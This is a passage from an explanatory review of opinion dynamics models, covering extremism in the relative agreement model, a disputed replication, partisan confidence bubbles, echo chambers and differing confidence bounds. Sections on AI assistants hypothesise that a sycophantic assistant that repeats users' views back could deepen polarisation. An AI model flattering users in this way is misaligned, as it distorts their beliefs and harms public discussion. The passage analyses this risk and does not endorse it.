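This indicator is 0 if no moderates become extreme, 0.5 if the moderates split evenly between the two extremes, and 1 if they all go to the same extreme. Different outcomes can give the same value. A value of 0 can mean a moderate consensus or several separate moderate groups, and with an uncertainty of 0.4 the model normally produces two or three groups. An average of 0.5 over many runs could mean that every run ended in polarisation, or that half the runs ended at one extreme and half in the middle.

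The researchers then ran 84,000 simulations of 1,000 people each, with ten runs for every combination of values of five parameters. When moderates were fairly certain, extremists converted only the people near them. When moderates were very uncertain, many extremists produced polarisation, while a few could produce a consensus at one extreme. When extremists made up 12.5% of the population, uncertainties between 0.5 and 1 among moderates led to polarisation. Above 1, each run ended either in the centre or at one extreme.

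Giving one end more extremists than the other made an extreme consensus more common, and a larger μ made polarisation more likely. Varying the extremists' uncertainty between 0.05 and 0.2 made no significant difference.

### How a balanced population ends at one extreme

An extreme consensus begins with moderates agreeing with each other. If moderates are very uncertain and extremists are few, the moderates mostly meet each other and their opinions gather near the centre. Occasional meetings with extremists make some moderates more certain, and they in turn make others more certain.

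The group's direction is settled when its uncertainty falls to about 1, the distance from the centre to either end. Suppose the group has gathered at 0.05 and its uncertainty has fallen to 0.98. Extremists at 1 are 0.95 away and can still influence it, but extremists at −1 are 1.05 away and cannot. Occasionally an extremist pulls a member of the group upwards. The rest of the group pulls that person back but moves up slightly, and after many repetitions the whole group has drifted to the positive end. If its uncertainty falls below 0.95 before it has drifted, extremists at neither end can influence it and it stays where it is.

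Fewer extremists can be more dangerous in the model because they leave moderates time to gather into a tight central group, which can lose contact with one extreme all at once and drift to the other. Large numbers of extremists pull moderates apart before that group has formed, which leads to polarisation.

Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues (2008), in *Probability distribution dynamics explaining agent model convergence to extremism*, confirmed this account by calculating how the shares of people at each opinion and uncertainty change, much as Ben-Naim and colleagues did for the plain model. In a version with the plain rule but changing uncertainties, they started 2.625% of the population at the negative extreme and 2.375% at the positive, and more than 90% ended at the negative extreme. But the process requires moderates to become more certain after talking to extremists from both sides,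 which they call "certainly a questionable assumption". Someone who hears two confident people contradict each other might well become less certain.

### The failed replication

Meadows and Cliff (2014) report in *The Relative Disagreement Model of Opinion Dynamics* that they tried to reproduce the 2002 results and got a different map. They had found no independent replication in more than 150 papers that cited the model, so in 2012 they published two of their own. Each wrote a separate program, one in Java and the other in Python.

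The two programs gave matching results, and all three outcomes appeared, but under different conditions than in the original. The average of y peaked at around 0.5, but was close to 1 in parts of the original map. Extreme consensus was not the majority outcome for any combination of parameters. High values of y required many extremists, whereas in the original they appeared with very few. When Meadows and Cliff increased the population from 100 to 1,000, the area of high values shrank, and they concluded that larger populations are more stable.

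They also argued that their map was more plausible because a population unstable enough to reach one extreme must sometimes split or stay in the centre instead, so the average of y cannot be close to 1. But the average can still be close to 1 if those other outcomes are rare.

Mathias, Huet and Deffuant (2016), in *Bounded confidence model with fixed uncertainties and extremists*, attribute the disagreement to the teams stopping their simulations at different times. Deffuant's team had replied in 2013 after running the Java program themselves. The program measured y after 40,000 meetings among 200 people, when the central group had often formed but had not finished drifting. When the same program ran for 150,000 meetings with 3% extremists and an uncertainty of 1.4, it almost always showed a drift to one side.

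In the reply, Deffuant's team also lowered the opinion at which someone counted as an extremist from Meadows and Cliff's 0.8 to 0.7, because many moderates settled just short of 0.8. With both changes and 240,000 meetings, the Java program often reached an extreme consensus in more than 80% of runs when extremists were few and moderates very uncertain. Deffuant's team acknowledged that the 2002 paper had not specified these details. Meadows and Cliff repeated their original conclusions in their 2014 paper and did not cite the reply.

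The reply is convincing on the main point. The extreme consensus appears in the critics' own program, and anyone can check this because the code and both changes are public. The claims that this consensus is never the majority outcome and that it needs many extremists are therefore wrong about where the model ends up. The lower limit does slightly weaken the meaning of "extreme", since 0.7 on this scale is 0.85 on the scale from 0 to 1.

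The map by Meadows and Cliff may be more useful, though, for describing what happens within a realistic time. In their runs, each person had about 400 conversations on the issue, or a little over a year at one a day. The longer runs in the reply gave each person about 2,400, which would take more than six years. For a population of 1,000, Deffuant's team measured the outcome after about 8,000 conversations each, or 22 years. Few issues stay unchanged for that long, and a real population might spend the whole period in what looks like a stable moderate consensus.

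Meadows and Cliff were also partly right about the effect of population size. Some of the extra stability they saw in larger groups came from stopping the simulations too early, because larger groups drift more slowly. But Deffuant also found, in *Comparing Extremism Propagation Patterns in Continuous Opinion Models* (2006), that an extreme consensus was significantly less common with 2,500 people than with 400, both in the relative agreement model and under the plain rule with changing uncertainties. One person's jump towards an extremist moves a large group less than a small one, and chance imbalances in the starting opinions are smaller. A very large population therefore needs a lasting imbalance between the two ends, rather than luck, to reach an extreme consensus, although the calculation from 2008 suggests that a slight imbalance may be enough.

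### Does the result depend on the exact rule?

The 2023 survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* repeats the 2002 conclusion that the relative agreement model produces extremes and polarisation more easily than plain bounded confidence. Later comparisons support the conclusion about polarisation, but an extreme consensus does not depend on the model's overlap formula.

Deffuant compared four models in which uncertainties change. Only two, including relative agreement, let a speaker's certainty directly increase their influence, and those two produced polarisation more often. The difference depended on μ. When Deffuant raised μ from 0.3 to 0.7, the plain rule also produced polarisation whenever moderates' uncertainty was above 0.6 and extremists made up more than 4% of the population. Random changes in opinion, larger for less certain people, altered the overall pattern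 very little.

Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, replaced the overlap with a smooth curve. In this smooth bounded-confidence model, someone with opinion x and uncertainty u gives another opinion x′ the weight

g = exp(−[(x − x′)/u]²)

and moves to (x + g·x′)/(1 + g), with the same formula for uncertainty. The moderate from the earlier example, at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.4, would move to 0.36 after meeting the extremist, and their uncertainty would fall to 0.88. With an uncertainty of 0.4, the moderate would move by less than 0.01. The same three outcomes appear as moderates become less certain.

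Whether uncertainty can change matters more. Mathias and colleagues held everyone's uncertainty constant under the plain rule, in a population of 400. An extreme consensus appeared only when the moderates' uncertainty was close to 1 and extremists made up less than 20%, but under those conditions it appeared every time. When moderates were much less certain, their opinions never settled. Each moderate kept moving back and forth as the two extremes and other moderates pulled on them, although the overall distribution of opinions stayed the same. In the relative agreement model, very uncertain moderates can end at one extreme because conversations gradually reduce their uncertainty to the critical level.

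The 2002 paper also tested Weisbuch and colleagues' rule, in which people's confidence bounds shrink as they exchange opinions, whoever the partner is. Under this rule, an extreme consensus never occurred and polarisation at the extremes was very rare, because moderates quickly became more certain and stopped listening to anyone with opinions as far from their own as the extremists'.

### How many people each person talks to

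All these results assume that anyone can meet anyone. In *The role of network topology on extremism propagation with the Relative Agreement*, Amblard and Deffuant limited the number of contacts each of 1,000 simulated people had, with 5% extremists and moderates' uncertainty set at 1.8. When people had few contacts, each extremist quickly converted those nearby, who converted their own contacts until they met converts to the other side. The population polarised into many local clusters at each extreme. Above a critical number of contacts, moderates could gather in the centre first, and the population could then drift to one extreme. The critical number was lower when contacts were more random and less confined to neighbours.

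A single extremist can win over everyone if there are no opposing extremists. In *Persuasion dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and Amblard (2004) placed one very certain person at 0.99, on the scale from 0 to 1, among 900 people, any two of whom could meet. If the others' starting bound was above about 0.5, they all eventually joined the extremist.

On a grid where people could talk only to their four nearest neighbours, the same extremist was less successful when the others were very open. The neighbours' opinions came so close to the extremist's that they began to influence the extremist in return, and everyone settled at a more moderate position. Deffuant found the same effect in some of the four models and suggested that the big risk for extremists is "to become normalized".

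### Extremists who were not there at the start

The range proof still holds in the relative agreement model, so nobody can become extreme unless somebody starts with an extreme opinion. Meadows and Cliff built their relative disagreement model to remove this requirement. It keeps the relative agreement rule but adds a probability λ that two people move apart if the gap between their segments is larger than the speaker's uncertainty.

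Suppose two people at −0.5 and 0.5 both have an uncertainty of 0.2. The first person's segment ends at −0.3 and the second's begins at 0.3, leaving a gap of 0.6. The relative disagreement is 0.6/0.2 − 1 = 2. If they react and the rate for disagreement is 0.1, each moves 0.2 away from the other, to −0.7 and 0.7.

Meadows and Cliff started everyone's opinions between −0.8 and 0.8 and still obtained all three outcomes, including an extreme consensus. Most runs ended in the centre, and all of them did when there was no repulsion. The model shows that extremists can emerge from ordinary disagreements, but only if people really do move away from those they disagree with.

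In Weisbuch's model (*From anti-conformism to extremism*, 2015), people who want to stand out from those around them become extremists by moving to the edge of the range of opinions. A few of them can draw many others along if they speak much more often than everyone else.

### What certainty from an assistant might do

None of these models includes an AI assistant, so any conclusions about assistants are inferences from the models' rules. They also depend on whether assistants change people's certainty about their opinions, which later experiments test.

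An assistant that makes moderates more certain, lowering their u, can shield them from extremists. For example, a moderate at 0 whose u falls from 1.4 to 0.4 stops responding to an extremist at 0.9. But the moderate also stops responding to some less extreme people, so the population may remain in several separate groups.

A smaller increase in certainty could make things worse. In the runs with 12.5% extremists, lowering moderates' uncertainty from 1.4 to 0.8 would move a population from a range where it sometimes stays in the centre to one where it ends in polarisation. An assistant that gives moderates good reasons to doubt their views could also leave them more exposed to confident extremists who do not use the assistant.

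An assistant that makes people with extreme views more certain should increase their influence on others, but mainly if they were unsure before. If the extremist at 0.9 had the same uncertainty as the moderate, 1.4, each would move about 0.16 towards the other. With an uncertainty of 0.1, the extremist moves the moderate by 0.45 and does not move at all. Reducing the extremist's uncertainty further cannot increase the moderate's movement, because the relative agreement is already at its maximum. This is consistent with the 84,000 simulations, in which varying extremists' uncertainty between 0.05 and 0.2 had no significant effect.

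A sycophantic assistant could make moderates harder to persuade and extremists more persuasive at the same time. In the relative agreement model, the stronger effect would depend on who uses the assistant most and how certain each group was to begin with.

The idea that certainty protects moderates also depends on people only ever moving towards each other. In the relative disagreement model, if the people at −0.5 and 0.5 had an uncertainty of 0.5, their segments would just touch and neither would react. With an uncertainty of 0.2 they would move apart, and with an uncertainty of 0.1 a single disagreement could send both to the ends of the scale. An assistant that made everyone more certain would therefore encourage polarisation in this model.

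Research on group discussion gives another reason for caution. In hundreds of experiments, groups that discussed a question freely tended to agree on a more extreme position than their members' initial average. Deffuant and colleagues could reproduce this shift by placing one very certain leader among uncertain moderates. But some psychologists attribute the shift to everyone becoming more committed as they talk, and in the smooth model a group of very certain people does not reach agreement. When the researchers instead made simulated people give more weight to opinions on one side of their own, the largest shifts occurred among the most certain people.

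Another difficulty is that u combines conviction, confidence, tolerance and openness to influence, as Deffuant and colleagues acknowledge, because no single word covers them all. An assistant could separate these by teaching someone enough to be confident in a moderate view while leaving them willing to hear a distant one. The model can't represent such a person, because a confident person has a small u and therefore ignores distant opinions.

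## Like-minded groups that reinforce each other: the partisan confidence model

In the partisan confidence model of Rahmanian and colleagues, people who agree make each other more confident instead of averaging their opinions. This is a form of directional updating, and it can make a whole group extreme even if nobody in it started that way.

The model draws on the psychologist Irving Janis's 1971 theory of groupthink. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group who hear few contrary views can become so keen to agree that they stop judging those views realistically.

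### Mild agreement as weak support for the extreme

Opinions run from −1 to 1. The sign of an opinion shows which side a person is on, and its magnitude shows how confident they are. At each step, everyone updates by the rule

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij |x_j(t)| [sgn(x_j(t)) − x_i(t)]

where sgn(x_j) is 1 if person j is in favour and −1 if j is against. The weights w_ij are never negative, each person's weights add up to at most 1, and they can change from one step to the next.

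Person i moves towards the end of the scale on j's side, not towards j's actual opinion, and j's confidence determines how strongly. The model therefore treats an opinion of 0.2 as weak support for the extreme position rather than as support for a mild one.

Suppose Anna is at 0.2 and Ben at 0.4, and each gives the other a weight of 0.5. Averaging would bring both to 0.3. Under the new rule, Anna moves up by 0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, to 0.36, and Ben moves up by 0.06, to 0.46. If Ben started at −0.4 instead, Anna would move down to −0.04 and Ben up to −0.26. So people on opposite sides still moderate each other in this model.

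### The tipping point, step by step

If a group is cut off from outsiders and every member is even slightly in favour, all their opinions approach 1 as long as they keep talking. Most groups hear something from outside, so Rahmanian and colleagues define a bubble number, γ, as the smallest ratio of inside to outside influence on any member of the group. (This γ is unrelated to the one Sîrbu and colleagues use for an algorithm's bias.) With a bubble number of 4, outsiders supply at most a fifth of the influence on any member.

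The proof considers the worst case for a group that is in favour. Its least confident member is at α, the others are no more confident, and every outsider is at −1. Fellow members pull this person up with strength α over the remaining distance 1 − α. Outsiders pull the person down with full strength over the distance 1 + α. The person moves up if

γα(1 − α) > 1 + α

At α = 0.1 this requires a bubble number above 12, because members this unsure have little influence on each other. At α = 0.9 it requires a bubble number above 21, because members' confidence can rise only slightly but can fall a long way. The requirement is lowest at α ≈ 0.41, where the bubble number must exceed 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83.

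Above that value, there is a range of confidence in which the group's influence wins. Its two ends, α₁ and α₂, are the solutions of

γα² − (γ − 1)α + 1 = 0

For γ = 6 this becomes 6α² − 5α + 1 = 0, or (3α − 1)(2α − 1) = 0, so α is 1/3 or 1/2. For γ = 8 it becomes 8α² − 7α + 1 = 0, so α is (7 ± √17)/16, or about 0.18 and 0.695.

| Bubble number | Outsiders' largest share of influence | Every member must start above α₁ | Every member ends at or beyond α₂ |
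|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 11% | 0.18 | 0.695 |
| 12 | 8% | 0.10 | 0.81 |

While the least confident member is between α₁ and α₂, the lowest opinion in the group cannot fall, and continued contact keeps raising it. Once everyone has reached α₂, nobody can drop below it. The same holds in reverse for a group that is against.

A group just past the tipping point need not become very extreme. With a bubble number of 6, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5, which is 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1. Raising the guaranteed minimum to 0.9 takes a bubble number of about 21, with outsiders supplying less than 5% of the influence.

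### How much isolation is really necessary?

An isolation of 5.83 guarantees the result even in the worst case, but that case is rare, and a group can tip with less. If the outsiders are at −0.5 instead of −1, they pull half as hard, and the threshold halves to about 2.9.

A more realistic case has two equal camps, one at x and the other at −x, with everyone hearing their own camp γ times as much as the other. Rahmanian and colleagues do not work this case out, but under their rule the two camps balance at x = (γ − 1)/(γ + 1), which is 0.6 when γ is 4. The camps stay polarised after a small disturbance only if γ exceeds 2 + √5, or about 4.24. With less isolation than that, a slightly stronger camp gradually pulls the other one across, and everyone then moves to the same extreme.

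In simulations, groups also moved towards extremes without meeting the conditions of the proof. Rahmanian and colleagues simulated 500 people with about 30 contacts each. In the first run, three bubbles of 159, 127 and 90 people had bubble numbers of 8, 6 and 12. Their average opinions started within 0.04 of neutral, and opinions were spread widely enough that each bubble contained many people on both sides of neutral. The groups still moved towards extremes, and the one with the highest bubble number moved furthest. In the second run, the whole population belonged to two bubbles, with average opinions of 0.06 and −0.08, and their medians moved apart over 200 steps.

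The rule explains how a divided group can come to agree on one side and then grow more extreme. If everyone in a large, isolated group hears everyone else equally, each member moves towards the group's average opinion divided by its average confidence. Suppose 60% of members are at 0.3 and 40% at −0.3. The average opinion is 0.06 and the average confidence is 0.3, so everyone moves towards 0.2. The minority crosses to the majority's side, and once all members are on that side, the group moves towards 1.

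Because every member must be insulated, the guarantee depends on the least insulated person in the group. If 99 members hear their own group ten times as much as outsiders and one hears it only twice as much, the bubble number of the whole group is 2. Treating that one person as an outsider may restore a high bubble number for the rest, so the model can still accommodate people who differ from each other.

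### Discounting the other side

In the full version of the model, people also give less weight to opinions from the opposite side. If they multiply the weight of those opinions by at most d, the bubble number threshold falls from 5.83 to 5.83d. With d = 0.5, the threshold is about 2.9. A group with a bubble number of 4 then has the same guarantee as a group with a bubble number of 8 that doesn't discount opposing opinions.

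People may also discount opponents' views more as they grow more confident. Rahmanian and colleagues simulated two bubbles in which a neutral person gave opponents full weight and a completely confident person gave them 40% of that. The bubble numbers were only 3.5 and 4, yet every member of one bubble ended beyond 0.63, and every member of the other ended beyond 0.71 on the opposite side.

Without reinforcement, discounting dissimilar opinions does not keep a connected group divided. In *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, Alvim, Amorim and colleagues modeled people who average opinions but give less weight to dissimilar ones. Their disagreement still disappears eventually if a chain of influence runs from every person to every other.

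### An assistant that repeats its user's view

Rahmanian and colleagues do not include an AI assistant, so what follows is an extension of their model, not one of their results. Suppose every member of a group gives a share a of their attention to an assistant that repeats their own opinion back to them. Everything else they listen to, inside and outside the group, shrinks in proportion. The assistant counts as inside influence because it is always on the user's side and never less confident than the group's least confident member. The bubble number rises from γ to

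(γ + a)/(1 − a)

A group with a bubble number of 4 gets up to 20% of its influence from outside. If the assistant takes 27% of everyone's attention, the outside share falls to about 14.6% and the bubble number rises just past 5.83. At exactly 5.83, the guarantee covers only groups whose members are all already at 0.41 or beyond, and it does not imply that they will go any further. If the assistant takes half of everyone's attention, the bubble number is 9, and a group whose members all start above 0.15 ends beyond 0.74.

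The result depends heavily on what the assistant replaces. If it replaces only time spent on outside sources, such as newspapers, the group reaches the threshold when the assistant's share is about 5%. If it replaces only time spent on conversations within the group, the bubble number stays at 4 however much people use the assistant.

In the town with two equal camps, a 5% share for the assistant, taken in proportion, would raise the bubble number from 4 to above 4.24. The split could then last, whereas one camp would eventually have won the other over without the assistant. An assistant that echoes everyone may therefore make polarisation more likely and an extreme consensus less likely.

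This argument assumes that hearing one's own opinion repeated is a reason to hold it more strongly. Batista and Griffiths explain how repetition can have this effect when a user mistakes examples that fit their opinion for independent evidence. But a user who recognises that their own opinion is being repeated has no such reason, and the model can't distinguish between the two cases.

### Why the model has no moderating assistant

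A neutral opinion has a magnitude of zero, so it has no influence under this rule. A user at 0.8 who asks an assistant about the power station and gets a perfectly balanced answer stays at 0.8. A mildly favourable answer, at 0.1, moves the user slightly up. Only an answer on the opposite side can move the user down.

A neutral assistant can make matters worse if it displaces outside sources. In a group with a bubble number of 4, an assistant that took up half the time members spend on outsiders would double the bubble number to 8, even if it expressed no views. This result comes from the rule alone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chatbot advice brought people closer together on average, which suggests that real assistants can moderate their users' views, but we cannot use the partisan confidence model to predict when they would.

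Other models of reinforcement treat neutral information differently. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, modelled people who accept evidence for their own side readily and scrutinise evidence against it. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and b measures the strength of the bias. A person at x, whose sources have an average opinion of s, moves to

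[wx + xᵇs] / [w + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s)]

where w is the weight they give to their own opinion. When b is 0, this is DeGroot averaging. As b grows, someone who leans towards 1 gives more and more weight to the support their sources offer for 1, and less to the support they offer for 0.

If b is greater than 1, each person has a tipping point. For b = 2, it is 1 − s, where s is the average position of the person's sources. With balanced sources, anyone who starts above 0.5 eventually moves to 1 and anyone who starts below 0.5 moves to 0. A balanced assistant would therefore drive strongly biased users to whichever extreme they already lean toward. If the sources average 0.6, everyone who starts above 0.4 ends at 1. If b is less than 1, people settle between the extremes, though often at a more extreme position than their sources. With b = 0.5 and sources at 0.6, a person ends at about 0.69.

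Dandekar and colleagues also placed people in two equal groups on opposite sides of 0.5. Let h be the ratio of a person's contacts inside their group to those outside, which in this set-up equals the bubble number. The amount of bias, b, matters more here than the amount of isolation, h. If h is above 1 and b is at least 1, one group goes to 0 and the other to 1. If b is between 2/(h + 1) and 1, the groups keep disagreeing without reaching the extremes, and if b is below 2/(h + 1), they agree at 0.5. With h = 4, for example, they agree only if b is below 0.4.

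Their analysis of recommendation systems is relevant to assistants that tailor their answers. In a catalogue of red and blue books, one algorithm recommended the book most closely connected to what a user already owned. In a very large catalogue, a user with 60% red books would practically always get a red one, so the algorithm pushed even unbiased users further towards their majority colour. Two other algorithms, which recommended something similar to a randomly chosen book the user owned, had this effect only on biased users. An assistant that always gives the best-matching answer may therefore cause more harm than one whose answers vary in proportion to the user's interests.

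### Reinforcement that fades when people stop talking

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, proposed a model in which opinions return to neutral unless other people keep them alive:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(cx_j)

The first term pulls everyone back towards 0. In the second, A_ij is 1 when i hears from j and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, extreme people have limited influence. The parameter c measures how controversial the issue is. When c is high, even people with mild opinions exert nearly full influence. Opinions have no upper or lower limit.

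Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose opinions started evenly spread between −1 and 1. With K = 3 and c = 0.05, everyone became neutral. With c = 3 and random contacts, everyone moved to the same side, some far beyond the starting range. With c = 3 and a strong preference for similar contacts, the population split into two opposing camps. The split is temporary if the preference is moderate, but its duration grows at least exponentially as the preference strengthens.

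For random contacts, the tipping point is at

c ≈ 1/[(1 + r)Km⟨a⟩]

where m is the number of people an active person contacts, r is the chance that influence runs both ways, and ⟨a⟩ is the average level of activity. Near neutral, these quantities determine how much influence reaches a typical person for each unit of opinion around them. If that influence exceeds the pull back to neutral, small leanings grow. With the settings of these simulations, the tipping point is at about 0.54.

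In this model, a neutral assistant can moderate its users without persuading them of anything. If people consult it instead of talking to each other, they reinforce each other's opinions less, and those opinions may fade. It would not have this effect in the partisan confidence model, where opinions persist even when nobody is talking.

Baumann and colleagues compared the model with Twitter debates on gun control, abortion and Obamacare. In both the model and the debates, the most active users held the most extreme opinions, and people mostly interacted with others who shared their views. The match supports the model but does not prove that these interactions made anyone extreme, since people who already hold strong views may post more and seek each other out.

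In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) added an algorithm that suggests new contacts. When it favoured similar people only weakly, the whole population moved to one side, with either side equally likely. When that preference passed a threshold, the population polarised. Recommendations based on shared opinions crossed the threshold sooner than those based on mutual friends. Giving mutual friends a small role alongside shared opinions kept the network connected and favoured moderate views.

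### Do like-minded people make each other more extreme?

Experiments on group discussion offer some support for reinforcement. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes the classic design by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, in which participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them alone again. According to *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025), participants who disliked American foreign policy disliked it more after talking to people who felt the same. *The Empty Chair* (2025) recounts a similar result from Colorado, where liberal groups moved left on three political issues and conservative groups moved right.

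In *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) compared like-minded groups with mixed ones in a larger experiment, with 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England. Most of them discussed a government immigration plan for half an hour by video call, in groups of six to eight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Conservatives started at 7.8 on average and Labour supporters at 2.2. After the discussions, the gap between the parties was more than one point wider in like-minded groups than in mixed ones.

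That comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from like-minded groups becoming more extreme and how much from mixed groups softening. Hobolt and colleagues report both changes for feelings about the parties, measured as the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, each rated out of 100. The gap grew by about 2 points in like-minded groups and shrank by 3.2 in mixed ones, so more than half of the difference came from the mixed groups softening.

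*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how far each person's stance was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during discussion in one-sided groups, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in two-sided groups. One-sided groups became more extreme whether or not their members had used an AI-guided exercise before the discussion.

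The first result fits the partisan confidence model, but the second fits its basic version poorly. Under that version, if the two-sided groups were evenly divided, members should have moderated each other considerably. A rough calculation from the average stance suggests that the two effects would cancel only if people gave opposing views about a fifth of their normal weight. If people discounted opposing views that heavily, a group would need very little isolation to move toward an extreme.

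A shift towards an extreme does not by itself show that agreement makes people surer. Turner and Smaldino offer a simpler explanation in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, which is that people with extreme views are more stubborn. They can raise a group's mean without any reinforcement, as the very certain leader did in Deffuant and colleagues' simulations. A better test would be whether people go beyond the most extreme opinion anyone in their group held at the start, which averaging cannot produce. This is hard to see in surveys because many participants start close to the end of the scale.

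The evidence for biased assimilation is also weaker than it once seemed. Dandekar and colleagues rely on a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which people on opposite sides became more extreme after seeing the same mixed evidence. Velez and Liu (2025), in *Confronting Core Issues*, note that in recent studies of hot-button issues, people have rarely grown more confident when they met opposing arguments.

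Like-minded discussion does not always polarise people either. Hobolt and colleagues review studies in which like-minded groups became more moderate when organisers set rules that encouraged respect and openness to other views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that structured discussion softened extreme opinions slightly more than expected from a control group, where extreme answers also tend to be milder the second time people are asked. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites a 2023 Facebook study in which like-minded sources were common but did not themselves polarise users.

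These experiments mostly measure one conversation, so they cannot show whether people would keep moving towards an extreme, as the models predict, or stop after a small shift. Reinforcement is also more plausible when people are deciding how strongly to support something than when they are estimating a fact. Someone who puts unemployment at 6% and hears an estimate of 8% has a reason to consider 7%, but no obvious reason to go beyond 8%. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* describes an experiment in which exchanging answers to politically charged factual questions improved people's understanding, even in like-minded groups.

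## People who differ in how far they will listen

The plain models give everyone the same confidence bound ε, and their consensus thresholds are about 0.27 when people meet in pairs and about 0.2 when everyone averages at once. In a real town, some residents will listen to almost anybody and others only to people who nearly agree with them. Using the average bound as if everyone shared it can give the wrong answer.

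### Agreement among people who would otherwise split

Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, gave each person in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model their own bound. When two people meet, each moves only if the other's opinion is within their own bound, so an open-minded person may move while a closed-minded one stays put. In one simulation of 1,000 people, half had a bound of 0.11 and half had 0.22. They reached a consensus, apart from small groups near the ends of the scale, even though both bounds were below 0.27. When everyone had a bound of 0.11, the population split into four large groups, and when everyone had 0.22, it split into two.

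Three people are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose Anna's opinion starts at 0.3, Ben's at 0.5 and Carla's at 0.7, and people who listen to each other move to the midpoint of their opinions.

| Confidence bounds | Final opinions of Anna, Ben and Carla |
|---|---|
| 0.04 for everyone | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |
| 0.22 for everyone | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 |
| 0.04 for Ben, 0.22 for Anna and Carla | all close to 0.5 |

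When everyone has a bound of 0.22, Ben's openness causes the split. If he meets Anna first, he moves to 0.4, and he and Carla are then too far apart to listen to each other. When Ben is closed-minded, he stays at 0.5 while Anna moves to 0.4 and Carla to 0.6. The two women are then close enough to listen to each other, and all three end up agreeing whatever the order of their meetings.

In Lorenz's simulation, closed-minded people in the middle have the same role as Ben. They keep a small central group in place after open-minded people with the same opinions would have joined one of the two large groups. Open-minded people then slowly draw the closed-minded people on both sides towards the centre. Lorenz found the same effect in the Hegselmann–Krause model, with 300 people and bounds of 0.11 and 0.19.

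This consensus is not guaranteed. When Lorenz repeated the first simulation with the same people but a different random order of meetings, they ended up in two large groups, and both drifted towards 0.

### Why the agreement can be far from the centre

When bounds differ, one person in a meeting can move alone, so the mean opinion no longer has to stay constant.

Suppose ten people follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Nine are closed-minded, with a bound of 0.04, and one is open-minded, with a bound of 0.22. One of the closed-minded people starts at 0.9, and everyone else starts at 0.7. Nobody would ever move if everyone's bound were 0.04, but all ten would agree on 0.72 after one round if it were 0.22.

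With mixed bounds, only the open-minded person listens to the one at 0.9, and moves up to 0.72. That is still close enough for the other eight to listen, so they move up slightly, and the open-minded person can then move a little further in later rounds. After nearly 140 rounds, all ten agree at about 0.86. The eight have moved most of the way to 0.9, although they ignored the person who started there for almost the entire time.

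Lorenz's drifts began from random opinions, with open-minded and closed-minded people spread across the whole range, and did not need a group of extremists placed at the ends of the scale. In one run, everyone gathered close to 1. In another, with 50 people following the Hegselmann–Krause rule, five open-minded people led everyone to an extreme consensus on the opposite side from where those five had started. When Lorenz kept the same opinions but made a different five people open-minded, they ended up between two closed-minded groups, listening to both but unable to bring them together.

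These are single runs, so they show that an extreme consensus can happen but not how often. Lorenz also mapped the outcomes for many pairs of bounds, but he started from a perfectly even spread of opinions and corrected rounding errors that made the two sides of the scale unequal, so the map could not show any drift.

### More open-mindedness can undo a consensus

Schawe and Hernández (2020), in *When open mindedness hinders consensus*, studied the Hegselmann–Krause model with confidence bounds spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. They simulated 16,384 people and ran the model 1,000 times for each of more than 8,000 combinations of the two values.

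With the lowest bound fixed at 0.05, the population was fragmented at first and began to reach consensus as the highest bound rose past about 0.22. It stopped reaching consensus somewhere between 0.32 and 0.38 (the paper gives both figures). The population agrees when bounds run from 0.05 to 0.3, even though their average of 0.175 is below the threshold of about 0.2 that applies when everyone has the same bound. It fails to agree when they run from 0.05 to 0.4, although the average is then 0.225, above that threshold.

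This happens because people move at different speeds. Nobody can move further than their own bound in one round, so closed-minded people near the ends of the scale need many rounds to reach the middle and other people near them along the way. Very open-minded people hear much of the population at once and move almost straight to the centre, leaving the closed-minded behind.

The loss of consensus is smaller than it sounds. In a run with a highest bound of 0.4, about 90% of people ended near 0.44, in three groups so close together that they would merge into one under a coarser count. Schawe and Hernández do not count this as consensus because the largest group contained only about half the population, although an opinion poll would probably show nearly everyone agreeing.

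### Hegselmann's correction

Hegselmann and Krause suggested in 2002 that outcomes change smoothly as ε increases. Hegselmann corrected this in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023), describing the changes as "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". In the most dramatic cases, a larger ε breaks up a consensus. Hegselmann credits Lorenz with describing this in 2006.

The original analysis missed many of these reversals, so Hegselmann developed a method that finds every value of ε at which anything changes for a given set of starting opinions. Molignini (2025) explains the procedure in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*. The method runs the model to the end with some value of ε and records the smallest distance that ever occurs between two people who are ignoring each other. Raising ε has no effect until it reaches that distance, which is called an ε-switch. The method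 then runs the model again with ε set to that distance to find the next switch.

In one of Molignini's examples, five people start at 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1. If ε is 0.374, their opinions after one round are 0.18, 0.18, 0.305, 0.68 and 0.84. The third and fourth people are then exactly 0.375 apart, so they ignore each other, and the group splits into three people at about 0.22 and two at 0.76. If ε is 0.375, those two listen to each other and all five eventually agree at about 0.42. A computer that rounded the gap up slightly would report a split instead of a consensus, which is why Hegselmann's method uses exact fractions.

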